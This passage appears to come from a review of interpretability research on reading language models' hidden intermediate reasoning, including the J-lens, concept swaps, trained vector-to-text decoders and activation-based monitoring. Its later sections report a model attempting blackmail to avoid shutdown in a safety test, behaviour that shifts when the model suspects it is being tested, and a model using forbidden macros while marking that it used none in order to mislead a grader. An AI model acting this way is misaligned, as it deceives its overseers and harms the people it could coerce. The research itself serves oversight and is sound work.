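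The averaging matters because a concept's effect depends on the question. If the question is how many legs an animal has, strengthening "spider" should make "8" a more likely output. Few of the 1,000 passages are about legs, so across them, strengthening "spider" should most consistently make the word "spider" itself more likely at some point. Gurnee and colleagues compared this averaging method with the tuned lens, a trained map that predicts the model's final output from an early vector. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate conclusion.

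Anthropic invited Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to review the work. Nanda (2026) points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the J-lens does only slightly better than vocabulary projection if one counts only effects at the current position. Most of its advantage comes from including words the model might say later.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens as a linear approximation of what the later layers do and examine the resulting bias. An estimate based on tiny changes misses effects that appear only when a concept is strongly present, and averaging can hide effects that point in opposite directions in different contexts. In Claude, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just predict the next word.

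### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

At each layer, the J-lens also gives every word in the vocabulary a vector of its own, a row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors to exchange one concept for another. Let V have the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as its columns:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts c of the two word vectors in h, and σ swaps them. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (1, 1, 0), and h is (6, 1, 3). Then h is 5 parts "spider", 1 part "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 3). Swapping the amounts gives 1 part "spider", 5 parts "ant" and the same remainder, or (6, 5, 3). Unlike an interchange intervention, the swap needs no second question to supply the new value.

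The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" became readable in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, it answered "6". Ants have six legs, so this is the error one would expect if the model uses the decoded animal.

For each of the 50 two-hop prompts, the replacement was chosen at random from the same category, such as another animal. The predicted new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures don't measure how often Claude reasons in two steps, because a swap can fail either when the model took a direct route or when the word's vector only roughly matches the model's own representation. Nanda expects such mismatches to do more harm when researchers edit a vector than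 when they read it, since removing an approximate direction leaves some of the concept behind.

A successful swap could also be misleading. If the vector for "spider" contained a bit of "8", and the vector for "ant" a bit of "6", swapping them might replace the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared this swap with swapping "8" and "6" themselves, at various depths. If the first swap worked only through a hidden answer, both should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate conclusion took effect about 17% earlier.

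The method also worked on a prompt that called for a decision. The model had last chosen option A, and the outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, then reply with a single letter. At the prompt's final full stop, "repeat" or "switch" was readable, depending on the outcome. Swapping one strategy for the other reversed the model's choice in both cases. Nanda finds this hard to explain unless the model first settles on a strategy and then works out the letter.

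### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

The vector for a single word accounts for little of what a model represents about a concept. To study the rest, Gurnee and colleagues built fuller representations without the J-lens. For China, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that hint at the country in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediate concepts. They approximated the result with a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors. This readable part explained about 10% to 15% of the variance, and they swapped it and the remainder separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

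| What the swap exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the single word | 60 |
| Readable part | 61 |
| Remainder | 28 |
| Remainder, with the readable part held fixed | 6 |

In the last row, the researchers kept the concept's readable part at its original value throughout the computation. The remainder then lost most of its effect, so it seems to normally work by changing the readable part in later layers.

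Some of this contrast arises because the lens selects directions for their effect on later words. The 25 words for China might also include "Beijing", which is an answer rather than an intermediate conclusion. But the single word "China" did about as well as all 25, and the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that changing one country to another will produce the right answer about the new one.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that one can build from a few J-lens vectors. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but Anthropic writes in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

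In that theory, many different processes can use whatever is in the workspace. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whether the prompt asked for the capital, language or continent. The answers changed to China's, so the model apparently stores the country in a form it can reuse for different questions. Most of the looped networks that followed links around a ring failed a comparable test.

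This reuse was far from universal. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It failed more often when the original concept was only weakly readable before the swap.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Most of these questions have one intermediate conclusion, but (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has two. Opus 4.5 answered it correctly without writing any steps. At the last position of the prompt, 21, 42 and 49 were all unreadable through roughly the first third of the network and then rose in the ranking together. They separated about 71% of the way through. The number 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and by 49 only in the final layers.

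This is the order in which a person would compute them. In Huginn, by contrast, the intermediate result and the answer of an arithmetic question rose together, with the answer ahead. Using activation patching, Gurnee and colleagues also found that each number affected the computation at the same depths where it was readable. They found the same depths when they represented each number by an average difference between vectors, without the J-lens, and Nanda gives this result particular weight. But the results cover only a sample of the layers, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look.

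In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" became readable, followed by "seven" in later layers. Across many such prompts, the results almost never appeared unless the instructions mentioned the calculation.

The arithmetic results seem to conflict with how poorly swaps work for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these swaps may fail because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because its vectors for those numbers don't line up with the vectors for the corresponding words. A number can be readable even if the word's vector is too inaccurate for a swap.

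### Information that never passes through the readable part

In some tasks, a model uses information without using its readable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped the name of that language for another. In a second experiment, the relevant information was the number of characters in each line of a text, and they swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties.

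| Task | Is the information readable? | Does the swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | No | No |

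After a swap to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez but kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all four language tasks, so its presence didn't indicate whether the model used it. In the last row, the model needs some measure of line length to break lines in the right place, but no number was readable. An overseer who relied on the J-lens would have missed that measure.

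This second pattern may not be general. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeats the line-length test on looped models, and Ouro was the only one in which the count was readable when the prompt asked for it and absent otherwise.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps. Written steps apparently replace some of the computation that otherwise depends on the readable vectors.

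### A conclusion about being tested

For oversight, the most important unspoken conclusions may be those about the model's own situation. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" were readable in the model's activations before it wrote anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty such words and ran the test again. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

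An unspoken conclusion seems to have been restraining the model, but Nanda notes that the edit may simply have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. The legs question doesn't have this problem, because its answer is a single word.

### Dallas in a smaller model

Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, the Dallas question and others like it. It answered 25 of 46 questions about US states correctly and 30 of 51 about countries. Many of its wrong answers were the intermediate step, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

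On the questions it got right, the J-lens typically showed the state at the name of the city from layer 7, while vocabulary projection did not show it until layer 22. The researchers then swapped the state or country at a single position, writing in the new one at four times the strength of the old:

| Swap | US questions, new capital given (%) | World questions, new capital given (%) |
|---|---|---|
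| State or country, at the city | 92 | 98 |
| The same, with directions from vocabulary projection | 38 | 25 |
| City for another city, at the city | 65 | 85 |
| State or country, at the last word of the prompt | At most 8 | At most 22 |

"Texas" was also readable at the last word of the prompt from layer 23, but swapping it for "California" there made the model output "California", not "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model derives the capital from the "Texas" at "Dallas" and doesn't use the one at the last word. That is probably right, although an edit so close to the output may make the model output the new word and hide any other effect.

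The results for the world questions are harder to interpret. At the last word, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, which would be expected if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. But the country swaps succeeded almost every time. A model with a memorised shortcut might still respond to a strong "Japan" in its vector, so a successful swap shows that the model can use the country, but not that it normally needs to.

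Swaps can also fail when the relevant word is in the vector. On antonyms and English–French translation, swaps worked at most 7% of the time, though copying the word's entire vector from another prompt worked 80% to 88% of the time. The J-lens ranked many of these words poorly even at their own positions, especially words with many meanings. "Flat" has 24 senses in WordNet, and averaging over contexts blurs them together. Zahedi and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a word is readable at its own position before trying to swap it.

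### Replications with mixed results

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Their tests with foreign languages and misspelled words gave results similar to Anthropic's, but the tests with arithmetic and rhymes did not. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or a weaker model could explain these failures.

The two-hop questions are more of a concern. Swapping the intermediate conclusion had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model represents a country and its capital in closely related ways:

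v(Paris) ≈ v(France) + v(capital city)

If so, swapping "France" also changes part of "Paris", and the model may not need a separate second step. In Claude, the difference in depth between the two swaps counts against this explanation. Nanda accepts the main finding, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but would use the J-lens to generate hypotheses more than to confirm them.

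Others question how much the J-lens adds. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that vocabulary projection ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after its author refitted the J-lens on more text. This is weak evidence about intermediate conclusions, because a method that skips ahead to the answer would also do well on this test. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, from the newsletter axrlab, relays Hoel's criticism that vocabulary projection already finds much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues also say. In Gemma, however, the J-lens made the state readable about 15 layers earlier than vocabulary projection did and gave far better directions for swapping it.

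### A readable strategy

An inference step also has a rule, and the J-lens sometimes reveals a word for that rule. Bhatia, Blank and Nanda (2026), in *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens*, asked Qwen for the least common multiple of two numbers, the smallest number that both divide. "Gcd" (greatest common divisor) became readable on every such question they tried. This suggests the familiar method of multiplying the numbers and dividing by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, that gives 2,430 / 9 = 270.

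The J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect on the answer, so the researchers estimated a separate vector for each value of the greatest common divisor. They averaged the model's vectors over 20 questions with that value and subtracted the overall average. When they replaced the vector for 9 with the one for 3, the model gave 810 as the least common multiple of 27 and 90, as expected if it divides the product of the two numbers by their greatest common divisor (27 × 90 / 3 = 810).

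An average over other questions is unlikely to contain the number 810, so the model must have combined the false divisor with 27 and 90. The readout had therefore identified a real part of the computation, even though its own vector played no role. The swap doesn't show the exact procedure, because a model that divides 27 by the divisor first and then multiplies by 90 would also answer 810. Bhatia and colleagues don't claim to have found the only method Qwen uses.

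### One word at a time

Puzzles like Bob's need more than a country or a number. Zahedi and colleagues studied a group of questions that Gemma answered with written reasoning, including deduction puzzles from ProofWriter and stories in which the model had to keep track of changes. In 63% of the cases Gemma got right, the final answer was the J-lens's top word somewhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A wrong alternative was the top word in at most 5%. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the final answer was the top word in only 5%. Gemma may therefore have completed some of the deductions silently, but the researchers looked only for the answer, not for the steps, and did not intervene.

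Even a search for the steps would be limited because the J-lens, like vocabulary projection, reads only single tokens. "Texas" and "spider" are single tokens, but two people with two properties could produce four readable words that don't show who has which property. Numbers can also be a problem, as Nanda points out, because many models split 22 into two tokens although they probably represent it as one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer words and phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses this limit. Reading a whole statement would require a decoder that can combine words into a sentence.

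## Models trained to translate reasoning vectors into text

Several teams have trained language models to translate vectors into whole sentences or solution steps. Some train the translator together with a latent reasoner, so that the reasoner's vectors become readable. Others train a separate model to describe the vectors of an already trained network. A fluent translator can produce a plausible inference step that the vector doesn't encode, so it needs stricter tests than a linear probe does.

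### A decoder for each thought

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with Coconut, whose training sometimes collapses when it uses more latent thoughts. In one case with five thoughts, accuracy on word problems fell to 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and projecting them onto the vocabulary produced mostly numbers and few operators such as + and −. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to Coconut's training, which doesn't specify which step each thought should contain.

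Their method, SIM-CoT, adds a second language model during training. This auxiliary decoder receives the k-th thought, zₖ, and learns to write the k-th step of the reference solution. If the step consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

step loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | zₖ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training adds the decoder's loss to the loss on the final answer and adjusts both the reasoner and the decoder. After training, the reasoner works without the decoder, which researchers can reattach to translate its reasoning vectors into text.

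One solution in the training data has the steps 12 × 3 = 36, 9 × 2 = 18, 17 × 2 = 34 and 36 + 18 + 34 = 88. The decoder receives neither the question nor the other thoughts, so it can't solve the problem from scratch. It can write the fourth step only if the thought it receives supplies 36, 18 and 34.

Even with this formula, the decoder can do some of the calculation. When it predicts 36 in the first step, it already has the correct tokens "12 × 3 =" and can do the multiplication itself. The loss therefore rewards the first thought for identifying the calculation, but hardly at all for containing the result. The decoder could likewise compute the 88 in the last step entirely by itself.

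*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) tries a similar decoder and points out another drawback. The training signal for the steps no longer passes directly through the output layer that produces the answer. As a result, a thought might work well for the decoder but be of little use to the rest of the model.

SIM-CoT improves accuracy. With GPT-2, it raised Coconut's score on word problems from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that writes out its steps. It raised CODI's score by only 0.6 points with GPT-2, and from 61.1% to 64.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 71.7% when it wrote out its steps. These gains don't show that the models use the decoded steps, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that, on graph questions, training on written solutions also improved models that made no use of their thoughts.

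### A whole solution in eight vectors

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) tested whether answers follow the decoded text. Its system, FLaRe, first trains an encoder to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder to reconstruct the solution from these vectors alone. The decoder reproduces about 99% of new solutions exactly.

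The reasoner, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, has no written solution to compress when it answers a question. It starts with eight vectors of random noise and gradually turns them into vectors that could encode a solution. It learns this by flow matching, which mixes noise with the encoder's vectors during training and has the model predict the direction from one to the other:

zₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · target

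velocity = target − noise

If an entry starts at −1 and its target is 3, the velocity is 4, and 20 steps of 0.2 bring the entry to the target. After the last step, the reasoner answers using the question and its latent thought, which is the full set of finished vectors. In a final training stage, the reasoner generates latent thoughts for new questions and trains on those that decode to the right answer.

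After this self-training, the decoded thoughts contained every result from the reference trace, in order, on 48.6% of the test questions. Random values passed the same test 0.1% of the time. CODI's thoughts passed on 38.5% of questions, but Ouali and colleagues read them with vocabulary projection, so the comparison is partly between a trained translator and an untrained one. Passing also requires the right final answer, which FLaRe's decoded solutions reached on only 62.6% of questions. Roughly three quarters of those solutions contained the full reference trace, and some of the others may have reached the answer by a different valid route.

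The model's own answers were right 59.1% of the time, less often than the decoded solutions. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn an imprecise vector into a well-formed solution. The decoder has 3 billion parameters, three times as many as the reasoner. Using a decoder of this size also improved the reasoner's accuracy, possibly because the encoder could leave out details that the decoder can recover. Any such details would appear in the translation without being explicit in the vector.

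The opposite mismatch appears when the reasoner takes one step instead of 20. It then answers 56.7% of questions correctly, but only 36.6% of its thoughts decode to the right answer. So on at least a fifth of the questions, the model's answer is right but the translation of its thought is wrong. The model must be relying on the question, or on information in the rough thought that the decoder mistranslates.

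### Problems that differ by one number

In one of Ouali and colleagues' examples, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model must find how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In a twin problem, Ann is 8, so the intermediate result is 16 and the answer is 19. The researchers ran the model on the twin problem, then inserted the resulting reasoning vectors while it answered the original question. The table covers the pairs in which the changed number alters an intermediate result.

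| Model | Decoded thought contains the twin's values (%) | Model gives the twin's answer (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| FLaRe before self-training | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe after self-training | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |

When FLaRe gave the twin's answer, the decoded thought nearly always contained the twin's values. In about 40% of pairs, though, the decoded thought had the new intermediate value but the model did not give the twin's answer. Ouali and colleagues attribute most of these cases to errors in the thought after that value. If the model uses the thought, it should give the same wrong answer as the decoded solution in those cases. Checking whether it does would be a good test of the translation.

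A fairer measure of how much a model uses the inserted thought counts only pairs in which the model can solve both problems unaided. Among such pairs, drawn from all 824 twin pairs and including those where only the answer changes, FLaRe followed the inserted thought in 91.4% of cases before self-training and 76.1% after. CODI did so in 68.4% and Coconut in 19.2%. Self-training made FLaRe more accurate but also more reliant on the question, and it still answered 39.3% of questions correctly without any thought.

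FLaRe clearly uses its thoughts, but this test can't show that it uses the intermediate results in them. The encoder compresses complete solutions, so the twin's thought contains the final answer, 19, as well as the intermediate result, 16, and the model could copy the 19. One could test this more specifically by encoding the faulty solution 8 × 2 = 16, 16 + 3 = 25 and inserting the resulting thought into the original problem. A model that copies the last result would answer 25, one that continues from the intermediate result would answer 19, and one that ignores the thought would answer 21. Because the encoder has trained only on correct solutions, one would first have to check that decoding the thought recovers the faulty solution.

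### Readable equations and unreadable sentences

These results come from solutions written as bare equations. Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (*KAVA*, 2025) trained one latent reasoner on equations and another on the same solutions written in ordinary sentences. Their method, KaVa, compresses the information that attention would read from a written solution and trains the latent thoughts to match it.

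In one problem, Mrs. Taylor buys two televisions for $650 each and gets a 25% discount. The equation and sentence versions of KaVa both answer correctly with 975. Vocabulary projection turns the equation version's first six thoughts into "650", "*", "2", "=", "130" and "0", which read 650 × 2 = 1300. The sentence version gives "total", "of" and then mostly dollar signs, with no intermediate result. Yet in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the two versions are about equally accurate on the word problems, with 56.5% for equations and 55.7% for sentences.

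Kuzina and colleagues suspect that the compression causes the difference. Equations are so short that compressing them loses little, and each thought can correspond to one written token. With longer solutions, a single thought may have to match information from several tokens, which no single word in the vocabulary can express. The steps may still be there in a form a trained translator could read, so the dollar signs aren't evidence that the model skips them.

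FLaRe's encoder also has trouble with sentences. Eight vectors were enough to exactly reproduce 98.5% of solutions written as equations, but only 43.8% of those written in sentences. This test is harsh on sentences, since a different wording counts as a failure even if the steps are right. But the reasoner also got fewer answers right with sentences (40.9%) than with equations (48.6%). Ouali and colleagues therefore recommend converting ordinary solutions into symbols before training. Being able to read the vectors may depend on someone having already put the reasoning into a compact notation.

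### Asking questions about another model's vectors

A translator for an existing model can't change the model's vectors to make them easier to read. In LatentQA, which Pan and others introduced in 2024, one language model learns to answer questions about another's vectors, which it receives in place of word embeddings. The researchers know the right answers because they gave the other model an instruction that determines what it will do.

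*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this training data. The instruction is to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question about the vectors is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes. Such data teaches a translator to recover instructions and topics. It contains no correct answers about intermediate conclusions, so the translator has to generalise to read those.

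In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained translators, which they call activation oracles, on a broader mix of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around a vector. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the oracles, even on tests quite unlike the training. In one test, a model had learned to give clues to a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle named both the word and the model's goal.

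*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with such tests called text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the vector and work out its answer from that text. For example, if the vector preserves the clues about the tree, the oracle could guess the word from them, as any player would. The paper proposes using better conversational data and vectors from several layers and positions, but predicts that a better training task would bring the largest improvements.

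Leading questions are another source of error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, confidently cited the memorability of a brand name, which had nothing to do with the answer. The researchers' simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

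### Descriptions that must rebuild the vector

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid questions altogether. In their natural language autoencoder, one copy of Claude turns a vector h into a text z of under 500 tokens. A second, shortened copy (R) has to rebuild the vector from that text. Training reduces the error:

error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

This requires no labels, so the training can use any text. To get the first model to produce sensible descriptions, the researchers trained it on summaries of the text that led up to each vector. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allowed a better reconstruction. This raised the share of variance explained in the vectors to between 60% and 80%, from 30% to 40% after training on the summaries alone.

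A description can contain false sentences and still allow a good reconstruction of the vector. Descriptions of ordinary text contained false claims at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed about the same throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the text's topic. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check a single claim.

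An inference step is usually a detail. The translation "The text is about Bob's appearance" would get the theme right without identifying the step "Bob is rough". One intermediate conclusion may also contribute so little to the vector that leaving it out of the translation barely affects the reconstruction. Error figures for claims about the input text don't carry over directly to claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text.

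In the clearest example of a silent calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a problem whose answer is 491 and had to use a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, supported this reading. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active as the model read the problem and outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. This is good evidence that the model calculated 491 silently, but 491 is the final answer, not an intermediate step.

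### Has the translator done the reasoning?

Text inversion is a more serious problem when reading inference steps than when reading topics. If a translator recovers the words "the state containing Dallas" from one of Claude's vectors, it can infer "Texas" by itself, and its output would be correct even if Claude had not yet made that inference. A linear probe can also learn part of a task, but a translator that is a language model has already learned that Dallas is in Texas.

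Hiding the question from the translator, as SIM-CoT and FLaRe do, helps only to the extent that the vector doesn't contain the question. Anthropic's descriptions are too short to reproduce a long context, but they sometimes quote parts of it, and a short question would easily fit in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. So those tests can show that descriptions improve during training, but not that the information comes from the model's own reasoning.

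Changing the vector while keeping the prompt the same gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Claude's vectors towards or away from a representation of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when they pushed the vectors towards this representation and less often when they pushed them away. A translator that only reconstructed the prompt would not have responded to the change. However, the changed model may also have written different replies, which could explain some of the effect.

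The same approach could test the translation of a step. Researchers could replace "Texas" with "California" in Claude's middle layers, then translate a vector from a later layer. The translation should be "California" if the translator decodes the altered conclusion, but still "Texas" if it reconstructs the question and solves it. As with probes, vectors from the earliest layers would be a useful control.

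Neither of these checks would show that the model uses the step. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description, have the second model turn both versions back into vectors, and add the difference to the original model's vector. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to one about a mouse. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. Those successes are also ambiguous, because adding a vector related to "mouse" could make the word more likely without changing any plan.

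Another experiment avoids this ambiguity. A user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. According to the descriptions, even numbers earn a reward, a fact Claude had to infer from the formula. Researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector difference at a single token. Claude gave more odd numbers than it did when they added a random vector. Since the edit named no new number, Claude apparently used something close to the conclusion in the description. Among the experiments with these descriptions, this one comes closest to testing an inference step, but it covers only one simple conclusion in one artificial prompt.

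### Use in monitoring

Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, whereas fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The tools can find things that a model doesn't say. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a task that forbade them and added a variable to its program indicating that it had used none. The tools' descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead the grader, though its written output didn't mention this. Investigators can check such a lead with other methods, so they can tolerate an occasional false description.

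Conclusions that the translations miss are harder to deal with. In the test where Claude could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the vectors at 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response. The translations revealed suspicion of a test less often than Claude's own writing did. They did not mention it even right next to where Claude wrote that the scenario might be a test.
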